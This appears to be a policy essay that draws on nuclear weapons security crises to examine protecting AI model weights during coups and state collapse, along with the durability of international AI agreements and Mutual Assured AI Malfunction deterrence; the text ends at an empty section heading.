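No frontier developer's home state has yet collapsed, so there is no direct evidence. The history of nuclear weapons is the best substitute, because governments have had to guard them through several political crises. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, found that four of the nine states that had built nuclear weapons went through severe political crises that affected the security of the weapons or control over their use: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. The nine exclude Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any.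 The effects ranged from a quarrel over secret files to a crowd on a runway, so the count overstates how often a state came close to losing a weapon. As far as anyone knows, nobody stole or used a weapon in any of the four cases.

People can read a near miss as proof of danger or as proof that the safeguards work. In a chapter of the same book, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan suggest three questions for deciding between the two:

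- How close was it? Under slightly different but plausible conditions, would someone have got hold of a weapon?
- What prevented the loss? A safeguard that somebody designed for the purpose counts in the system's favour, while luck and improvisation count against it.
- What did the organisation learn? If it changed nothing, the same thing could happen again.

The first question is usually the hardest to answer. Bunn points out in *Beyond Crises* that for most of these cases, nobody knows in detail how close the state came to losing control or what the people trying to seize control had planned.

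### Algeria, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. Far to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, French scientists and soldiers were preparing a plutonium device for France's fourth nuclear test. They had postponed the test to 1 May because the device was not ready.

De Gaulle heard about the coup early on Saturday morning and ordered the site to bring the test forward. General Maurice Challe, one of the rebel leaders, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test and knew him well, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels because it would "always be useful". Thiry avoided giving a clear answer. On Sunday the commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the rebels and also pressed Thiry to delay the test. Some of the troops at Reggan sympathised with the coup,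 so the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise.

Thiry eventually refused the rebels and went ahead with the test. His staff sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy as a decoy while an engineer drove the device's core about 50 km to the test tower in his own small Citroën. The generals in Algiers had given up four hours before the device exploded at 6:05 on Tuesday morning. The test took place in sandstorm conditions that would normally have postponed it. The yield was about one kiloton, but the designers had expected at least six.

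Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed these events, concludes that the device was never really at risk. The rebels had not planned to seize it, and they could not have used it as a weapon, because it could explode only with equipment fixed inside the tower. De Gaulle mainly wanted to show the world who was in charge. The argument is convincing about the risk of a nuclear explosion, but the rebels could have used the device for blackmail without being able to detonate it, and staff at the site feared that they would.

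Pauly and Sagan are less reassured, because the outcome depended on one man, Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request, and nobody had designed the system to ensure his loyalty. They also question whether the French put the firing equipment in the tower for security or just for convenience. Thiry's choice was harder because the base answered to Paris for the tests but to the Sahara command, which had joined the rebels, for law and order.

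It is hard to say what France learned about custody. The country kept testing in Algeria until 1966, four years after Algerian independence. But in 1962 de Gaulle had the constitution changed so that voters elected the president directly, partly because he thought a president needed that legitimacy to have sole control of nuclear weapons.

### China, 1966 and 1967

In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his opponents in the Communist Party. By September, engineers at the factory in Qinghai province that developed China's warheads had split into rival factions. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated parts of western China. It exploded as planned. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, wrote that if the warhead had gone off early or missed its target area, the consequences would have been "too ghastly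 to contemplate". He called the test an "assignment", which suggests that somebody had ordered it, though some people thought it was unauthorised.

The struggle then reached the nuclear sites. In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy some of them, but Nie had the group intercepted. In February the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to take over the Lop Nur test base if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards. Later that month, troops retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai's capital killed 169 civilians. Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law on the province in March and sent the army to take control of the warhead factory.

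The Chinese case may have been a closer call than Algeria, because armed groups tried or threatened to take nuclear sites by force. The records available to Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, were too limited for anyone to be sure. By design, a separate organisation called 22 Base held the warheads, and the missile force had no control over them in peacetime. Martial law, by contrast, was an emergency measure, and it worked because the army still obeyed Zhou.

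China seems to have learned the most of the four. By 1969 it had begun to move its central warhead store to a remote mountain area, and it later kept most of its warheads there, with only a few at each missile base. Stokes cannot tell how much the unrest influenced the move, because China also feared a Soviet attack and had surveyed the new area as early as 1958. China has to move warheads by road and rail before it can use them, so it has accepted a slower response in return for tighter control.

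### The Soviet Union, from Baku to the coup

In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan rose up against Soviet rule. According to a participant who spoke anonymously the following year, bombers at an airfield near Baku were about to fly nuclear weapons out when a crowd of civilians blocked the runway. The crews also heard that armed men were coming in trucks or buses. The lead captain had his gunner fire the bomber's cannon into the concrete and gradually move the line of fire towards the crowd until the people scattered, and the bombers then took off.

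A source from a different agency confirmed the outline of this story, but much about Baku is still unclear, including whether the weapons had code locks. If the account is right, the weapons were nearly lost, and one officer's improvised decision prevented it. The attempt to make the weapons safer had also exposed them, because they were easier to attack on a runway than in a bunker.

Soviet leaders reacted quickly by withdrawing tactical weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields, from most of the outlying republics. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter, believes that by spring 1991 these weapons remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says they were still in 14 of the 15 republics after the coup that August. If so, Moscow learned much less from Baku than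 Sokov thinks.

The coup began on 18 August 1991. The plotters, who included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. Three officers in a guesthouse about 100 metres away were minding his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising a launch. Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had terminals of their own. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony that the officers later gave to Russian prosecutors.

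| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18 August, 16:32 | The officers lost their television and all their links except a radio telephone to the local exchange. |
| 16:35 | The exchange told them that there was "a breakdown". |
| About 16:40 | General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the watch commander that the links would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew. |
| After 17:00 | In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose unit ran the president's terminal, learned that the link was down. |
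| About 17:15 | The head of the KGB's bodyguards told the watch commander that it was "none of your business". The direct line to Gorbachev was dead too. |
| 19 August, 7:45 | A duty officer told Boldyrev that a rock slide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions. |
| 8:30 | A general ordered Boldyrev to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. |
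| Morning | Guards at Foros turned away the relief crew, who learned about the coup from a radio that a border guard gave them. |
| By 14:00 | The crew left Foros with the terminal. |
| 19:40 | They took off for Moscow in the president's plane. The terminal was useless by then because its memory had been wiped. |

Gorbachev lost control for about three days and regained it only after the coup had failed and he had returned to Moscow. Sokov tells some of this differently, saying, for example, that Boldyrev flew to Foros and collected the briefcase himself.

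### Whether the plotters could have launched

Gorbachev could not have ordered a launch while the plotters held him. Specialists disagree about whether the plotters could have done so.

- Boldyrev testified that without the president's terminal the whole command system stopped working.
- Tsypkin also thinks that no single faction could have seized control. He cites reports that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders, and that operators in Moscow switched off the other two terminals.
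- Sokov believes that the other two terminals gained full powers once the president's went silent. Their holders could then have raised the alert level and ordered retaliation if the warning system reported an attack. He does not know whether they could have struck first.
- Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor, concluded that nobody had needed the briefcase, because senior generals in the army and the KGB controlled the weapons. Moiseyev claimed to have changed the codes and shut the politicians out, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*
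- Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, said that the chief of staff could launch by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's, and thought the plotters had probably obtained both. He was speaking to the Los Angeles Times for *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991).

These accounts disagree mainly about a first strike, since even Tsypkin accepts that the general staff could have retaliated against an attack without the president. It also matters whether Moiseyev supported the coup. The Los Angeles Times first reported that he had, then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Several witnesses had reasons to sound reassuring. Moiseyev needed to show that he had acted responsibly, and Gorbachev wanted Western support when he told the American senator Sam Nunn, two weeks later, that he had "absolutely" kept control.

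Sokov's best evidence is that somebody raised the alert on 19 August. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk recalled crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that morning, for the first time he could remember. The order reached the base even though the head of the air force opposed the coup. A submarine commander described a similar alert in the Northern Fleet. Two men's memories are weak evidence, but if they are right, the coup's opponents had not cut the plotters off from the weapons by that morning. The main danger was probably a false alarm, since the generals who had just seized power would have had to decide whether it was real.

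It is therefore unclear how close the Soviet Union came to a disaster, or how much the technical safeguards mattered compared with the caution of a few commanders. In response, Moscow moved the leaders' bodyguards and telephone lines from the KGB to separate agencies. But it apparently did not change the command system itself, so the military could still take control of the weapons if it isolated a president.

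### Removing weapons from the new republics

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than 3,000 strategic (long-range) warheads were left in newly independent Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had said it would give up nuclear weapons, but its new military staff had already studied whether it could keep them. The missiles were a poor deterrent against Russia because their minimum range was too long to hit Moscow. Even so, Russian specialists thought Ukraine could gain operational control of the weapons within nine months.

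Meanwhile, the officers guarding the weapons had to decide which country to serve. In February 1992 about half the officers of a bomber division at Uzin swore loyalty to Ukraine. In May the staff of two warhead stores did the same, which gave Ukraine physical control of some warheads but not the codes to arm them. Ukrainian units also received an order to swear loyalty to Russia that was apparently meant only for troops in Russia, and this clerical error may have made things worse.

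Ukraine halted the return of tactical weapons in February but let it finish in May, and the last strategic warheads left the three countries in 1996. The code locks helped by giving time for the removal, which otherwise depended on politics and money. The United States insisted that the new states join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and Ukraine could not easily afford the industry it would have needed to maintain an arsenal. Gorbachev had not reassured Nunn, who promoted an American programme to help remove the weapons. It became law within months of the coup.

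Because the withdrawals were rushed, record-keeping was often poor, and some stores had to take more warheads than their safety limits allowed. Sokov found no evidence that any warheads went missing, but the poor records make it harder to be sure.

### Pakistan's divided authority in the 1990s

Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, died in a plane crash in 1988. For the next decade the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power uneasily. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan kept the nuclear programme's secret files. When he and the prime minister resigned under army pressure in July 1993, he gave the files to the army chief. They stayed at army headquarters through later changes of government.

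In his chapter on Pakistan, Feroz Hassan Khan argues that this turmoil threatened the weapons less than many outsiders believed. He joined the army's nuclear directorate in 1993, so he knows the system well but has some reason to defend it. His argument is plausible for the weapons themselves, since the army stayed united and kept control of the programme.

The scientists were harder to control. The engineer A. Q. Khan had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory since 1976 with considerable independence. He could go directly to the president, the prime minister or the army chief, and no single authority had full oversight of him until after the military coup of 1999. During the 1990s his smuggling network copied three warhead designs. One, originally Chinese, went to Libya and perhaps elsewhere. The network digitized the other two, which were more advanced, and other buyers may have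 received them.

Sokolski and Tertrais mention the copied designs only briefly, and the chapter on Pakistan does not cover sales of designs at all. The book's most reassuring case study therefore leaves out the only confirmed loss in the four cases. Pakistan had guarded its weapons much better than its information. In answer to Pauly and Sagan's first two questions, this was an actual loss rather than a near miss, and nothing prevented it.

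The government learned from this and brought the laboratories under a National Command Authority with a permanent staff. The head of that staff admitted in 2006 that the state had failed in its oversight but denied that it was complicit. By then it was too late to get the designs back. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed files, including weapon designs, that investigators had seized from members of the network. It later found that its own prosecutors still had copies.

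### Why weights are more like designs than warheads

Model weights are more like Khan's files than like the device at Reggan. Guards can discover the theft of a warhead by counting the rest, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. Governments struggle to track even physical material. Bunn notes that the United States could not account for 2.8 tons of its plutonium, although he thinks waste and measurement errors, not theft, explain the gap.

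Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen warhead design. Building a bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, while running a model takes only computers that people can buy or rent. A stolen model loses some of its commercial value as rivals release better ones, but nobody could recall it, and it could still help with a cyberattack years later.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, is still a useful guide to protecting model weights. It lists 38 ways to steal them and sets out five levels of security, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most determined operations by the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access the weights. The researchers judged that no developer could yet reach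 the top level, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies.

That advice makes sense while the government is stable. In a coup, the agencies that helped protect the weights might try to take them, and they would already know how the defences worked. If the state collapsed, those agencies might not be there to help.

One common protection is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, which works because the files are so large. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was doing this. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. The limit helps against hackers, but soldiers who had taken over the building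 could carry the drives out.

Encryption is a better defence against soldiers if the keys are kept somewhere else. It works much like the code locks on nuclear weapons. Pauly and Sagan warn that even the best of those locks only delay a thief, who can eventually take the weapon apart. Good encryption could protect a stolen drive for much longer. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so whoever seizes a working machine may be able to copy the weights from its memory. To prevent this, the staff would need to shut the machine down and erase any keys on it before it was seized. Wiping the memory of Gorbachev's briefcase made it useless in a similar way.

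If one person holds the key to a model, plotters could threaten that person. A developer could instead split the key into five parts so that any three would restore it. If each keyholder had an independent 10% chance of giving in to threats, the chance that at least three would do so would be a little under 1%. The developer could also still recover the model if two keyholders disappeared. But the calculation fails if all five live in the same capital, because one coup could reach them all.

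Developers should also plan for the years after a collapse. Bunn argues that actual thefts of nuclear material did not take place amid political turmoil, and he considers complacency the bigger problem. Bunn is right that none of the confirmed thefts happened during a coup. But of the 18 cases of stolen or lost material that governments confirmed for 1993 to 2007, ten date from 1993 to 1995, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1992, when Russian inflation reached about 2,200%, one employee stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium without a buyer, and the authorities found out by accident. An unpaid technician with access to model weights might steal them in the same way, and could do it much faster.

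### Data centres in the wars of 2026

Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and in 2026 they became military targets. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* called this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and judged it very likely deliberate. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* reported that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response.

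Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of their data at several sites. According to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this failed in the Gulf because the strikes damaged several sites at once. In September, AWS said it had been unable to restore access to the data at two of the three sites.

Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in October, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The first strike, on 8 October, hit a site housing two of the three supercomputers belonging to Yandex, a leading Russian technology company. Within three days, Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites, including one at Kaluga that Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts at 63 megawatts. It then hit sites serving Russia's biggest bank and a social network.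 Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not three. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years.

Russia was especially vulnerable because its law requires companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine had put copies of its critical data in allied countries, which limited the damage from Russian strikes. With model weights, each extra copy makes it less likely that the model will be lost but more likely that someone will steal it. Pauly and Sagan describe the same problem with Pakistan's warheads, which are harder to steal when locked up in one place and harder for an enemy to destroy when spread out. Since theft is the greater danger to the public, a developer should probably keep few copies, perhaps including one encrypted backup abroad with the keys in a third country.

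None of these attackers tried to capture a data centre, so the strikes are weak evidence about a coup. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that data centres are protected against intruders but not against drones or missiles, and that someone could hold them hostage. The protection against intruders would make it hard for a small group of trespassers to get in, but it might not stop an army unit or a mutinous guard force.

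Whoever seized a data centre would also need a large supply of electricity, cooling and skilled staff to keep it running. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* identifies the cooling, fire suppression and access control systems as weak points. The electricity supply is another. When Russia attacked the power system in Kharkiv in January, internet traffic in the region fell by about half, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A government that had lost a data centre could therefore make it almost useless by cutting off its power, an option it would not have with a stolen warhead.

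A power cut would stop the rebels from training a new model or serving millions of users, but they could still run a few copies of the weights elsewhere. A server with eight AI chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts, which a portable generator can supply, and one or a few such servers can run many large models. Cutting the power could also hide a theft if the only records of who had copied the weights were in the same building, so those records should be kept elsewhere.

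### Who would obey whom

In most of the nuclear cases, the weapons stayed safe partly because particular people made good decisions under pressure. Peter Feaver, another contributor to the book, describes the pessimists' view that technology is only as effective as the procedures for using it, and procedures only as effective as the people who carry them out. The decisions of Thiry and the bomber captain at Baku fit that view. Replacing guards and operators with AI systems would weaken this protection, as researchers studying AI-enabled coups warn.

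Data centre staff would face a choice like Thiry's with less preparation. Nuclear officers had military training and a clear chain of command, and many in Ukraine still changed sides. A data centre technician might work for a contractor in a cloud company's building that holds a developer's weights. If armed men arrived with papers from one of two rival governments, the technician would need to know whose orders to follow and whether to erase the keys. Developers could agree on a procedure with the cloud companies in advance and rehearse it, including for the loss of several sites at once. They should require two people to approve an erasure, because a plotter could otherwise use the procedure for sabotage.

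Developers would also have to act early. In October 1991 two leading Soviet scientists urged Gorbachev to move the nuclear weapons in the other republics to Russia. The Soviet Union still existed and Gorbachev still had the authority on paper to move them, but experts at the foreign ministry thought it was already too late, because Ukraine would reject any action without its consent and Kazakhstan would probably object too. A developer that waited until its government had clearly lost control might find that whoever now held the roads, the power supply or the building would not let it remove the weights.

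## Testing agreements and deterrence between states

An agreement between states can fail if a signatory changes leaders, splits into factions or fails to control its own developers, and no court can force it to honor the agreement. An assessor should ask whether each promise would outlast the leader who made it. If the regime also relies on threats, someone in the threatened state has to receive the threat, take it seriously and have the power to comply.

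### Whether alliances survive new leaders

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied military alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They tested whether states were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end after a new leader took power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader. Non-democratic states were more likely to do so, but such a change had no effect on the chance of an early end in democracies, which change leaders often.

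In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) found that democracies were also steadier in their votes at the United Nations and their use of sanctions. The exception was trade, where new leaders with new supporters changed course in democracies too. In *Book Talk*, an interview about this research, Mattes (2023) gave two reasons for the general pattern. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so one leader's supporters usually overlap with the next one's. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow a change. For example, President Trump often attacked NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance and the United States stayed in it.

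This steadiness has limits, since Trump left the Paris climate accord, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty. Mattes worries that polarisation could weaken it further if leaders no longer need moderate voters and start to undo policies simply because the other side made them. Her data end in 2018, too early to show whether that has happened.

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Leaders broke 105 of them and renegotiated the main obligations of another 75, so 59% ended early by choice. The table shows how each of several conditions changed the risk of an early end, with the others held constant.

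| Condition | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| A member's political institutions change | 53% higher risk of an early end |
| A member's share of world power changes by more than 10% | 88% higher risk of an early end |
| The members are democracies | 55% lower risk of violation |
| The alliance also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower risk of violation |
| The alliance has a fixed term or exit conditions | 168% higher rate of renegotiation |
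| The members formally ratified the alliance | No clear effect on violation |

The first row measures a shift towards or away from democracy, which is a bigger shock than a new leader. If an alliance had a 5% yearly risk of ending early, such a shift would raise its five-year risk from 23% to about a third. The results on alliance design are less certain, because friendly states may be more willing to cooperate on other matters, and their friendship, rather than the alliance's design, could explain why they keep their promises.

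States can also keep an alliance in force during peacetime and then fail to honour it when an ally needs help. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) reports that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time.

### How states leave treaties

Most treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,000 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawal is therefore ordinary, though rare compared with the number of memberships.

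Governments sometimes abandon commitments without a change of leader. *Paths towards coalition defection* examined democracies that withdrew from the Iraq war. Governments often withdrew under the same leaders who had sent the troops. A change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new leader was on the left and no election was near.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar history. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It outlasted Trump's first term, and President Biden agreed to extend it in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. But inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin, who had led Russia for most of the treaty's term, suspended his country's participation. The treaty allowed only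 one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026, with no replacement agreed.

A pandemic, a decision by a long-serving leader and an expiry date did more damage to New START than three changes of American president, which did not end it. An assessor should therefore look at an agreement's inspections and end date as well as the election calendar.

### The AI declarations and the US-China talks

American support for broad AI declarations has already changed with the presidency. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, as did China. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the Trump administration refused to sign that summit's declaration.

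US talks with China show more continuity. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Biden and Trump have very different supporters but reached similar positions with Xi, perhaps because the US and Chinese governments both fear an accidental war. The September 2026 dialogue on "super intelligence" and its channel for serious incidents are too new to have been tested by a change of leader.

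If AI agreements work like alliances, China's promises are probably safest while Xi and his supporters hold power, and most at risk when someone with a different base of support succeeds him. He has led the country since 2012 and has no obvious successor. The evidence is more reassuring about the United States, but part of what keeps democracies steady doesn't apply here, because presidents made these promises on their own and a successor could drop them without asking Congress.

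The promises also leave future leaders much freedom. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes, 2012) contrasts defence pacts, which commit later leaders to close military cooperation, with consultation pacts, which leave them more discretion. The incident channel resembles a consultation pact, and its terms are so vague that a future president could ignore it without visibly breaking a promise.

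Tying AI safety to other subjects might make an agreement last longer, as non-military cooperation seems to do for alliances. Sharing reports of AI accidents, or cooperating against criminals who use AI, may be a safer link than trade. Trade is the obvious candidate because the two countries already argue over chip exports, but it is also the policy that new leaders in democracies are most likely to change, and a trade dispute could end the safety agreement too.

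Changes in national power may threaten an AI agreement more than elections do. In the alliance data, such changes raised the risk of an alliance ending early more than changes in domestic institutions did, and a sudden lead in AI could shift power faster than an ordinary arms build-up. Alliances are only a loose comparison, though, because allies want each other to be strong, while the United States and China are rivals.

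### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence is attractive because it seems to need less trust than agreements do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

Testing agreements and deterrence both start from the fear that one state might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If that state kept control of the AI, it could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome threatens the rivals, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects its rivals to do this has less reason to start such a project.

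They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. Suppose an AI system does research 100 times as fast as a person, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year.

Rivals would respond in steps, beginning with spying and then secretly tampering with training data, model weights or chips. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, and missile strikes on data centres would be close to the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want states to make each step clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

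Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They see it as a way to give states some years to set up better verification.

MAIM can also depend on unreliable agreements. Its simplest form needs no treaty, but the more stable forms require states to open their data centres to inspection and refrain from fortifying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites two treaties as precedents. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed flights over members' territory. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies the following year.

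### Seeing a rival's project

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that governments would see enough of rival projects to deter them.

- *Chips and data centres are incomplete clues.* The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than its rivals, partly because of better algorithms.
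- *Progress may be too fast.* A developer could make a breakthrough before its rivals' spies understood what they were seeing.
- *Many organisations do the work.* At least a dozen American developers were building frontier models, some of them at several sites.
- *Spying is itself provocative.* An agent who is monitoring a project can also steal from it.

Governments might overlook a real bid for dominance, or they might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. An invented example shows how hard it is to avoid both mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Intelligence services would raise the alarm in 80% of such years, and also in 10% of years without a recursion. A true alarm would then occur in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be false. Stricter standards might cut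 false alarms to 2% of years without a recursion, but the services would then miss half of all recursions, and about 43% of alarms would still be false.

A divided government makes these errors more likely. In 2002 American intelligence agencies disagreed over whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and the State Department's analysts doubted it. The United States invaded the next year, and inspectors later found no such programme. An impaired or frightened leader might also seize on the most alarming estimate, or never read the dissent.

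Private development makes it harder for a rival's spies to track progress. The public learned only in December about codebreaking research that American companies had been discussing with their government since the summer. Foreign spies may have known earlier, but a government that relied on published research would not have.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Rivals will spy on each other anyway, and inspections would give them better information. They add that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to respond. Red lines can also be somewhat vague. American generals, for example, have said they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be.

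This is a fair answer about where the danger comes from. It is less convincing about false alarms, because a government that has promised to sabotage any recursion will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has not. Inspections would help most, but the developer would have to admit the inspectors, and its government would need the power to force it to.

### Disabling the project

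Drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia this year confirmed that attackers can put large data centres out of action for months. Stopping a project for good is harder, since a developer with a backup of its model weights could resume work elsewhere. If several private companies were close to a recursion, sabotaging one might just put another in the lead.

MAIM also conflicts with the need to protect data centres during a coup. Rivals must be able to disable a site, so its owner should not fortify it too heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this by recommending security that would stop terrorists and disloyal staff but not the most capable states. These attackers are hard to separate in a fractured state, where a rebel army unit with terrorist aims might have military weapons.

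Governments also have to control their own saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military hackers need little prompting to prepare attacks on AI data centres because this is already part of their job. That makes the threat more believable, but a routine operation could also continue while leaders try to calm a crisis, as Allison's organisational model would predict. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane on a routine air-sampling flight strayed over the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. A hacking unit could cause similar confusion by setting off old malicious code during a crisis.

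### Whether the threatened side would stop

Deterrence also needs a rival who compares the costs of stopping and continuing. A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let W be the value a leader puts on winning the race, S the value of stopping, and L the value of carrying on and suffering sabotage. If the project has a chance p of getting through, the leader does better by continuing when

pW + (1 − p)L > S, or p > (S − L)/(W − L).

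The table uses invented values for three leaders who would all gain 100 by winning.

| Situation | S | L | The leader continues if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage would bring wider losses | 0 | −50 | 33% |
| Sabotage would cost only the project | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Stopping would probably cost the leader's job | −40 | −50 | 7% |

The middle row reflects an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on defending its project, and that its rivals could keep escalating. This lowers both L and p. But if they are right, sabotage alone does not deter a determined state, and MAIM depends on the threat of a wider conflict.

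The last row shows why a leader's job security matters. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) model democratic leaders who usually avoid international disputes unless they face a high risk of removal. They then "gamble for resurrection", risking a large loss for the country because they expect to lose office anyway. The model covers disputes rather than AI projects, but the incentive looks similar. Shortly before an election, a president might refuse to halt a dangerous project if halting it would look like surrender, or might order an attack on a rival's project for the same reason.

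An impaired leader may have ordinary values and still misjudge the odds. If p is really 10% but a drunk, ill or badly advised leader thinks it is 50%, the threat fails even in the top row. In August 1974, when President Nixon was about to resign and aides doubted his state of mind, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before obeying unusual orders from the White House. His instruction may have made the world safer, but it also meant that a foreign government could not have known who would decide how to answer a threat.

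A split government makes that problem worse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, a foreign threat could have reached Gorbachev, who had no power to act on it, or the plotters, who might not have controlled every unit. A warning sent through the new incident channel could fail in the same way if the official who answers speaks for only one faction.

### Private developers under foreign threat

If China threatened to sabotage an American project and the White House agreed to stop it, officials would still have to make the developer comply, and they have limited legal power to halt training in the United States. The export controls of June 2026 worked only by restricting foreign nationals' access, and the NSA's later request for a pause in cryptography research relied on the companies' cooperation.

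China may find it easier to make its developers comply, because the leading ones have close ties to the state and must assist it on request, according to AI Frontiers. Evidence from alliances suggests that the United States is better than China at keeping formal promises after a change of leader, but it may be worse at making its companies carry them out. China can probably order its developers to stop more easily, though a faction that seized power could also order them to start again.

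Sabotage does not need the other government's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it also need not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the attack. A cyberattack can stop a private training run even if the developer's government could not. Companies might also respond to the threat directly, because investors would hesitate to pay for a data centre that a foreign power had threatened to destroy.

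A government that could not restrain its own company might still feel obliged to defend it. An attack on a listed American company would cost ordinary shareholders money and look like an attack on the country. China could set out to stop one reckless developer and end up in conflict with the US government, even if that government had also wanted the developer to stop. A statutory power to halt a training run would make American promises more believable and reduce the need for sabotage, but it would need limits so that officials could not use it to punish critics.

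### Actors whom threats do not move

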